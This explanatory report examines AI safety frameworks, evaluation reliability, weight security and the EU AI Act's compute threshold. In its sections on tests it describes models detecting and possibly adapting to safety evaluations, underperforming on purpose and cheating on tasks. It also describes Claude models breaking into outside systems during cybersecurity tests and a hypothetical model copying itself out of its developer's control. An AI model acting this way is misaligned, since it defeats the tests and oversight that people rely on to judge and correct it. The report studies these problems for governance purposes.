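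Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A later claim is that, even if this is wrong, the company's protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose the chance of such hidden misalignment were 1 in 100, and the protections would stop a catastrophe 60% of the time. The remaining risk would be 0.4 in 100. This calculation only works if the 60% figure holds for models with hidden misalignment. A model that can hide its goals from every test might also be unusually good at avoiding the monitoring, and then 60% would be too optimistic. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that covert abilities are stronger than expected. The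 report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

A safety case gives reviewers much more to dispute than a published tier alone, because they can challenge a particular step in the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did this with the previous report, the February edition, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

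The disadvantage is the lack of a checklist. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. An inspector from a country with little expertise could check a list of controls but would struggle to judge eight claims about a model's hidden goals.

### Protecting the weights

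All these safeguards fail if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without filters. In 2024, the American research institute RAND set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
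| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

AI may already have made the right-hand column outdated. An amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for about twenty attacks like the quickest one on Zero Energy, though a defended company should be harder to break into. Still, a budget that bought an amateur's work in 2024 may soon buy work closer to a professional's.

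Google's framework refers directly to RAND's levels. Its 2025 version recommended level 2 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. The September 2026 update raised the recommendation for the first group to what Google calls "2+". OpenAI uses its own list of controls instead of a RAND level.

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can help design new biological weapons or automate research. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. For models that can automate research, its own plan includes ambitious security projects and detailed logs of its AI development, which other AI systems search for threats. For those that can help design new biological weapons, it promises protections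 at least as strong as ASL-3.

Under that recommendation, the security a developer needs depends on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, so members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. If the United States and China both joined, a developer might need less protection than if either stayed out. Governments would have to trust each other a good deal to rely on this, since a state can sign an agreement and keep spying.

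The ASL-3 security standard does not cover some of the attackers who are hardest to stop. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that needed the standard, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders and employees controlled by a foreign state. The company called the change minor. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous answers through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This may be right, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had changed the requirement to fit the security it already had.

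### What is known about compliance

Outsiders know little about whether developers meet their own standards, partly because a full description of a company's security would help attackers. The companies themselves disclosed most of the known lapses. In its first review, in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush.

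A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters, a central ASL-3 safeguard, were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its own Risk Report, which counts in the report's favor. No test of the model would have revealed the lapse, because the fault was in how the company had set up its service.

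Anthropic now commissions a yearly outside review, which checks only whether it followed its procedures. It must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can also ask for such a review. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

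### Companies as their own judges

Critics object that a company that controls its own tiers can relax the rules when a competitor catches up. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy replaced its rule for deploying models with plans for the company and recommendations for the industry. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. If all its competitors have strong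 protections, it promises to match them. It promises no delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

The companies reply that a promise to stop alone could make things worse. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to its clause. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

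Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, then nearly always took more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the story. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic this influence but also speeds the field up.

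Two decisions in autumn 2026 show that AI companies sometimes hold back models without a law requiring it. Google withheld its strongest model from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 30 September 2026). Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Both decisions probably cost the companies money, but either company could reverse its decision at any time.

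In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, takes a middle position. It prefers honesty about a company's limits to promises that nobody will keep, and it welcomes the extra information in the Risk Reports. But the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and GovAI worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. For an international scheme, the details of the new policy may matter less than Anthropic's underlying conclusion that no single company can keep the overall risk low and that governments should harmonise their standards of evidence.

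### When the thresholds fail

The frameworks mostly describe how to prevent harm, so they would leave a gap even if every judge were honest. The March 2026 paper by Mengesha examines what happens if prevention fails, though it argues from experience in other fields and does not compare the policies clause by clause. In one of its examples, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. In another, a model copies itself out of a company's control and then fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. The frameworks sort risks by category and have no explicit trigger for either case.

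Mengesha traces the gap to incentives. A company that keeps emergency staff ready or delays a release pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups of players could avoid a disaster by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds lie and cannot tell what the others would do.

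The proposed remedy is a register run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. It could reward good plans with access to public computing or government contracts, and companies might post a bond they would lose if they failed to act.

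With such a register, a Kenyan official who read about Zero Energy could have looked up what OpenAI, the British government and Nairobi's banks had planned for such a model. The plans might not have been good. Some companies would also resist filing them, because vague commitments leave more room to negotiate with regulators. Mengesha accepts that a register could not guarantee cooperation, and asks only that it work better than improvising.

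## How reliably tests place a model in a tier

In November 2026, using the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model also scored 100%, but only with a special setup that OpenAI's models need to perform at their best. A scheme with a line at 80% would have put the model in a different tier depending on the setup.

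ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, publishes results for both setups, which makes the effect of the setup unusually easy to see. The same effect can occur in a test of hacking or biology, where the score may determine a developer's duties under its own thresholds.

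### A worked example

Suppose a scheme puts a model in its strict tier if the model completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and one model's true rate is 45%. That means the model would complete 45% of an endless supply of such tasks under the tester's conditions, so it belongs just below the strict tier's threshold.

If a model's true success rate is 45%, a tester with 40 tasks should expect 18 successes. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from that number, is about 3.1 (√(40 × 0.45 × 0.55)). The model will therefore get the 20 or more successes needed for the strict tier in about 32% of tests. With 400 tasks, the tester should expect 180 successes with a standard deviation of 9.9. The strict tier then requires 200 successes, which is two standard deviations above the expected result, and the model will reach it in only 2 to 3% of tests.

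Now suppose a second tester lets the model keep better notes and retry after a mistake, and the model's true rate under these conditions is 60%. An attacker could do the same, so the model belongs in the strict tier after all.

| Number of tasks | Chance of 50% or more with weak elicitation (true rate 45%) | Chance of 50% or more with good elicitation (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
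| 40 | 32% | 93% |
| 400 | 2 to 3% | Over 99.9% |

The first tester's extra tasks make a correct placement less likely. With weak elicitation, a 40-task test still places the model in the correct tier about a third of the time, by chance. A 400-task test almost never does, and the tester will report the wrong tier with a narrow margin of error.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 400 tasks are 40 software flaws in ten slightly different versions each, a model will tend to pass or fail all ten versions of a flaw together, and the test will be little more precise than one with 40 tasks.

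Tests of whole attacks are often much smaller than this, because a realistic network takes months to build. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later a newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the line between two tiers were 50%, the newer version would have been placed in the higher one. But a model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer attempts in 27% of such tests, and six or more in 26%, so these two scores could easily come from equally capable models. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

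A small test can be enough when the result is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate below 78% would do so less than one time in twenty, so 12 runs were enough to show that the model exceeds a 50% threshold.

### One model, many setups

The two setups use different harnesses, the term The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses for the scaffolding around a model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

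*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a full set of results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model computes before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
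| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The same model weights scored between 17.5% and 99.9%, depending on the setup and effort level. On the standard setup, a tester who left the effort on "low" would have recorded less than a third of the model's score at maximum effort. Giving all testers the same budget would not have removed the variation, because the adapted setup cost less at every effort level. The twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total, which is expensive for testing one model on one set of games.

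Even the company that built a model can fail to notice weak elicitation. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to two settings that had not been enabled, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses long conversations. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

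OpenAI had a good reason to look for those settings, because a low score on a famous benchmark is embarrassing. When a model scores low on a test for dangerous capabilities, the result is convenient for its developer, so even an honest developer may never wonder whether two settings were off.

Other people can also add tools after a model's release. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, connected its harness to Anthropic's Opus 5 and reported a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16%. The company is advertising its own product, so the comparison may be flattering, but the gap is nearly 70 points and would probably still be large after allowing for exaggeration.

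Even a careful list of approved tools would leave out the ones a model makes for itself during a test. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, the model wrote a set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements.

ARC Prize says its standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while its adapted setup measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Assigning a risk tier requires something closer to the adapted setup, because a criminal will use whatever works best. But if a company's model reached the strict tier only on a custom setup, the company could fairly complain that its competitors had an easier test, unless the testers had worked equally hard on every model.

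### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The programmer Simon Willison lists that score beside the model's 42.4% on ExploitGym, another security test. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% and 30.3% on the two tests, respectively. Both models would be above a treaty line set at 50% on ExploitBench but below one set at 50% on ExploitGym.

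ExploitGym is the more useful of the two for future models because there is still room for scores to improve. A score of 100% establishes only a minimum level of capability, since the model can do everything in the test and perhaps a great deal more.

One way around this is to measure how long a task the model can handle. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 5-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert 5 hours.

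This scale has no upper limit in principle, but in practice it is limited by the length of the longest tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original figures took people 8 hours or less. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there were few very long tasks and some of their human completion times were guesses.

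Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $960,000 at $300 an hour. After a year, these tasks might also be too easy for new models.

By November 2026 METR had new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In February, AISI had estimated a slower doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, though the two institutions use different tasks.

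A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). Suppose a treaty set a threshold of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Starting from 27 hours, the best public model would need 2.6 doublings to reach it, which would take about nine months, until August 2027. If governments needed two years to negotiate the text, the model would pass the threshold well before they signed. By then the horizon would have grown a hundredfold to 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

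The trend may not continue, and people who study it closely have trouble predicting it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, this seemed much too low. In November the best public models were close to 24 hours, but on different tasks, so the forecast is hard to judge.

Outside analysts have found that the growth rate of models' time horizons is easier to measure than a model's exact horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised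 the horizons by 28 to 47%.

A tiered scheme depends on knowing each model's position. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, and the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans about thirteen months. A government could therefore be sure that models were approaching its threshold without knowing whether a given model had crossed it.

Tiers set at equal multiples of task length may be unevenly spaced in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If tiers were set at these three lengths, a model might pass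 the first two almost together.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will sabotage its user's work or go beyond the access it has. It can also affect capability tests if the model deliberately does badly.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. AIAIAI.FYI's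 *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has the same problem.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Researchers have begun to look for this suspicion by translating a model's internal activity into words. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that models showed signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. Mythos Preview showed such signs in about 29% of test transcripts. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 comes from a different kind of test, so the two figures don't show that suspicion tripled in a few months.

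A test could greatly underestimate misbehaviour if the model acts differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model exceeds its permitted access half the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester will see misbehaviour in 2% of them (4% × 50%). In normal use, where it suspects a test 1% of the time, the rate will be almost 50%. No one has shown that a released model behaves like this, and a model that suspects a test may well act as it would have anyway. But the tester could not tell from the test result alone whether the model had changed its behaviour.

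Testers can look for deliberate underperformance. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the review found many cases of cheating, which makes scores too high. The method depends on the model writing down its actual reasoning. Anthropic says the later Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which was "not always verbalized".

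A more realistic test should arouse less suspicion, but it can also be more dangerous. The agents in AISI's July incident had internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. These changes protect people outside the test, but they may also remove tools that a criminal would have, in which case the tests will underestimate the model's ability.

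Models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and they were online. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that has worked on hundreds of practice networks may come to treat a real hospital's network as another exercise.

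### From test tasks to real harm

Even a perfect measurement of test performance would not directly measure real-world risk. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, and a success rate on a set of tasks measures neither.

Test tasks tend to be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours could therefore reliably do about an hour of OpenAI's own research work. The comparison converts a general index of AI ability into METR's scale, which adds some error, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

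The gap between test performance and real-world capability is probably smaller for hacking, because an attacker knows at once whether a password works. It may be larger for biological weapons, because a good written plan can still fail in the laboratory.

A test with a 50% success threshold can also understate the danger, because an attacker can try many targets. A model that could break into only one hospital in ten would fall far below that threshold. But if each attempt cost $50, as the quickest attack on Zero Energy did, a criminal could use the model to try twenty hospitals for $1,000 and have an 88% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9^20).

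### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. In the worked example, a scheme could place a model in the strict tier if it succeeded on at least 15 of the 40 tasks, instead of 20. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would then miss the strict tier in only 4% of tests. But a model with a true rate of 35%, well below the line, would be placed in the strict tier in more than 40% of tests. Using more tasks reduces this second error. With 400 tasks, a cut-off of 184 successes gives about the same protection, and the 35% model would almost never reach it.

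A margin large enough to cover chance variation in test scores is too small to cover a poor test setup. Covering the setup would have taken a margin of 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and nearly 70 for Opus 5, and a 70-point margin would put almost every model in the strict tier. A margin to cover progress between reviews would also have to be very large. If governments reviewed the 160-hour threshold once a year, they would need a tenfold margin to stay ahead of the trend. They would therefore have to act at 16 hours, which the best public models passed before the end of 2026.

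Repeated testing accounts better for tools that appear after release, provided that the testers update their setup each time. It also reduces the role of chance, but only if the scheme sets the rule for combining results beforehand. Suppose the model with a true rate of 45% is tested four times, with 40 fresh tasks each time. If the scheme pools all 160 tasks, the model is placed in the strict tier 12% of the time. If a single score of 50% is enough, that rises to 78%. Writing fresh tasks is most of the added work, and if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, all four results will be distorted in the same way.

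Several independent testers can catch weak elicitation, because one may find settings that the others missed. The scheme should use the highest of their scores rather than the average. If three competent teams get 45%, 48% and 60% on large sets of tasks, and someone has checked that the model didn't cheat, the best guess at what an attacker could achieve is 60% or higher. Each team therefore needs enough tasks to make its own score reliable.

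Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. When METR judged whether its GPT-5 results were misleading, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is reasonable, especially when the information might speed up a competitor with weaker protections. But without the redacted evidence, a ministry in Nairobi or Brasília can't check the conclusions. And if testers all borrow the same tasks, they will have the same blind spots.

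Human-uplift trials, such as Anthropic's comparison of people planning with and without its model, come closest to measuring harm. About 17 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a large effect, such as a model raising the share of people who complete a laboratory task from 10% to 50%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, which could still matter a great deal, takes about 200 people in each group. If everyone worked for two days, that trial would require 800 person-days of supervised work for one threat and one model.

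Such a trial might take six months from recruitment to results, and at the present rate time horizons grow about threefold in that period. The participants are also paid volunteers with a deadline, whereas a terrorist group could spend a year learning to use the model well. Trials are probably best kept for the few decisions where a wrong tier would have very serious consequences, with cheaper tests for the rest.

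The last remedy is to let a model's tier placement expire unless someone renews it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release cannot be the main means of control, and that control should rely more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and recurrent authorisation. Under such a system, a model might stay in a lower tier for six months. It would then move into the strict tier unless its developer had submitted it for a new test. The developer would have the most to lose from delay, and the testers would not have to prove anything for the stricter rules to apply.

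Live monitoring has an advantage over any laboratory test, because models seem to classify their situation as a test far less often in normal use. But it reduces privacy, since someone has to examine what customers do with the model, and it reveals some problems only after they have harmed people.

If an institute had to test 30 models twice a year to renew their tiers, it would have to complete more than one full evaluation a week, and a backlog would push harmless models into the strict tier as their placements lapsed. The threshold between tiers would also need regular review, because renewing a model's placement doesn't update a threshold that the whole field has passed. A lapsed placement could stop companies from hosting an open-weight model and public bodies from buying it, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

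## The European Union's legal class for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, starts with the amount of compute used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model belongs to the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. Developers can count training compute without testing the model, whereas capability tests are expensive and their results depend on who runs them.

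*Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes a definition of systemic risk as a risk that comes with the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread through products other companies build on those models. The systemic-risk class is separate from the Act's "high-risk" category, which sorts AI systems by use, such as hiring or border control.

Most general-purpose models fall into a lower class. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, lists the Commission's indicative criteria for identifying them: at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks. A model below the compute threshold can still count as general-purpose, and one above it can fall outside the class.

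| Class | How a model gets there | What its developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Roughly 10²³ FLOP and a wide range of tasks | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | All of the above, and also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attackers |

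### Who has to prove what

*Article 51* of the Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. *Article 52* lets the developer argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class.

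The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it shows that the model's abilities or impact match those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can send such an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

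Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk: its number of parameters; its training data; its training compute; the kinds of input and output it handles; its test results and autonomy; its reach among businesses; and its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Like the factors for judging 5G suppliers, the criteria have no weights and no overall threshold. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

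The compute threshold therefore determines who carries the burden of proof. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and nobody is sure how dangerous either is. The company that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP must show that its model is safe enough to leave the class, while the company that used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP can wait for the Commission to act.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which lets it amend a detail of a law. The European Parliament and the Council can only accept or block the change, and they normally have three months to object. That is fast for legislation, but by METR's latest estimate, the length of task that AI models can handle nearly doubles in that time. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026.

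### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³), which is 10% below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

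The Act counts the computing used for the main training run, later refinement, and generating synthetic training data. If the main run takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other two add 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the model is in the class.

The hardware gives a second estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that rate. At 40%, 8,000 chips would finish the main run in about 33 days. An auditor could check the figure against invoices from a cloud company. But if the chips had run at 45% instead of 40% for those 33 days, the main run alone would have taken just over 10²⁵ FLOP.

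Compute is therefore a less exact measure than it looks, and a model very close to the threshold can end up on either side of it. But an error of an eighth is small compared with the errors in capability tests, where a change of setup can multiply a model's score.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A company planning a large training run has to reserve thousands of chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. The EU can therefore require developers to give notice as soon as they learn that they will cross the compute threshold. A test result comes much later, when someone may already have stolen the weights. The amount of compute also doesn't depend on a tester's skill, and a model can't lower it by recognising a test.

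Compute was a fairly good stand-in for capability when lawmakers agreed on the threshold in 2023, because developers were improving their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. Lawmakers expected it to need adjusting. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, and provides for individual designations of models they miss.

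### Where the number misleads

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token. That base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A month later, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described how more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were undermining the threshold.

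Better algorithms weaken the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold every year. If training becomes three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2023 would take 27 times less by mid-2026, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is not far above the level at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose.

Distillation lowers the count further. If a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of answers from a stronger model, the training takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Producing the answers might take another 8 × 10²³ FLOP if the stronger model uses 200 billion parameters per token. The total is less than an eighth of the threshold because the stronger model's own training, where most of the ability came from, would probably not count.

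The threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely with its reasoning effort, although its training compute did not change.

Specialised models may be outside the law altogether. The American Arc Institute trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission can only designate general-purpose models, and a model that processes DNA and does little else probably isn't one, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider.

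Moving the threshold can't solve all of this. A lower one would cover more efficient models like R1, along with many harmless ones, and a higher one would exempt old, large models but miss even more of the efficient ones. The threshold works better as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine. Officials also need the power to designate capable models below it, which they can hardly use without test results. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for a designation, and both have to be tested.

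### The company's own tiers inside the class

Developers, rather than the law, grade models within the class. They do so under the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

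For each of these, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier at models that can find known weaknesses in a small network and another at models that can break into a well-defended one without help. It must then explain which tier its model has reached and why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

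The code requires at least one tier above the model's current level. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest cyber tier, so the company would apparently have to define a higher one. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but as a signatory the company needs tiers for them. The code therefore fills some gaps in voluntary frameworks, though it lets each company set its own thresholds.

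Signatories also have to write a good deal down:

- A safety framework sets out the tiers, the planned safeguards, and an estimate of when future models will reach the next tier. The company reviews it at least once a year.
- A model report, normally due by the time of release, describes the model, the tests and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. It also covers the safeguards and any outside evaluation.
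- Incident reports have deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights.

The full documents go to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for models. The public gets summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risk. A Kenyan ministry would therefore see little of the evidence, even if the model was on sale in Kenya.

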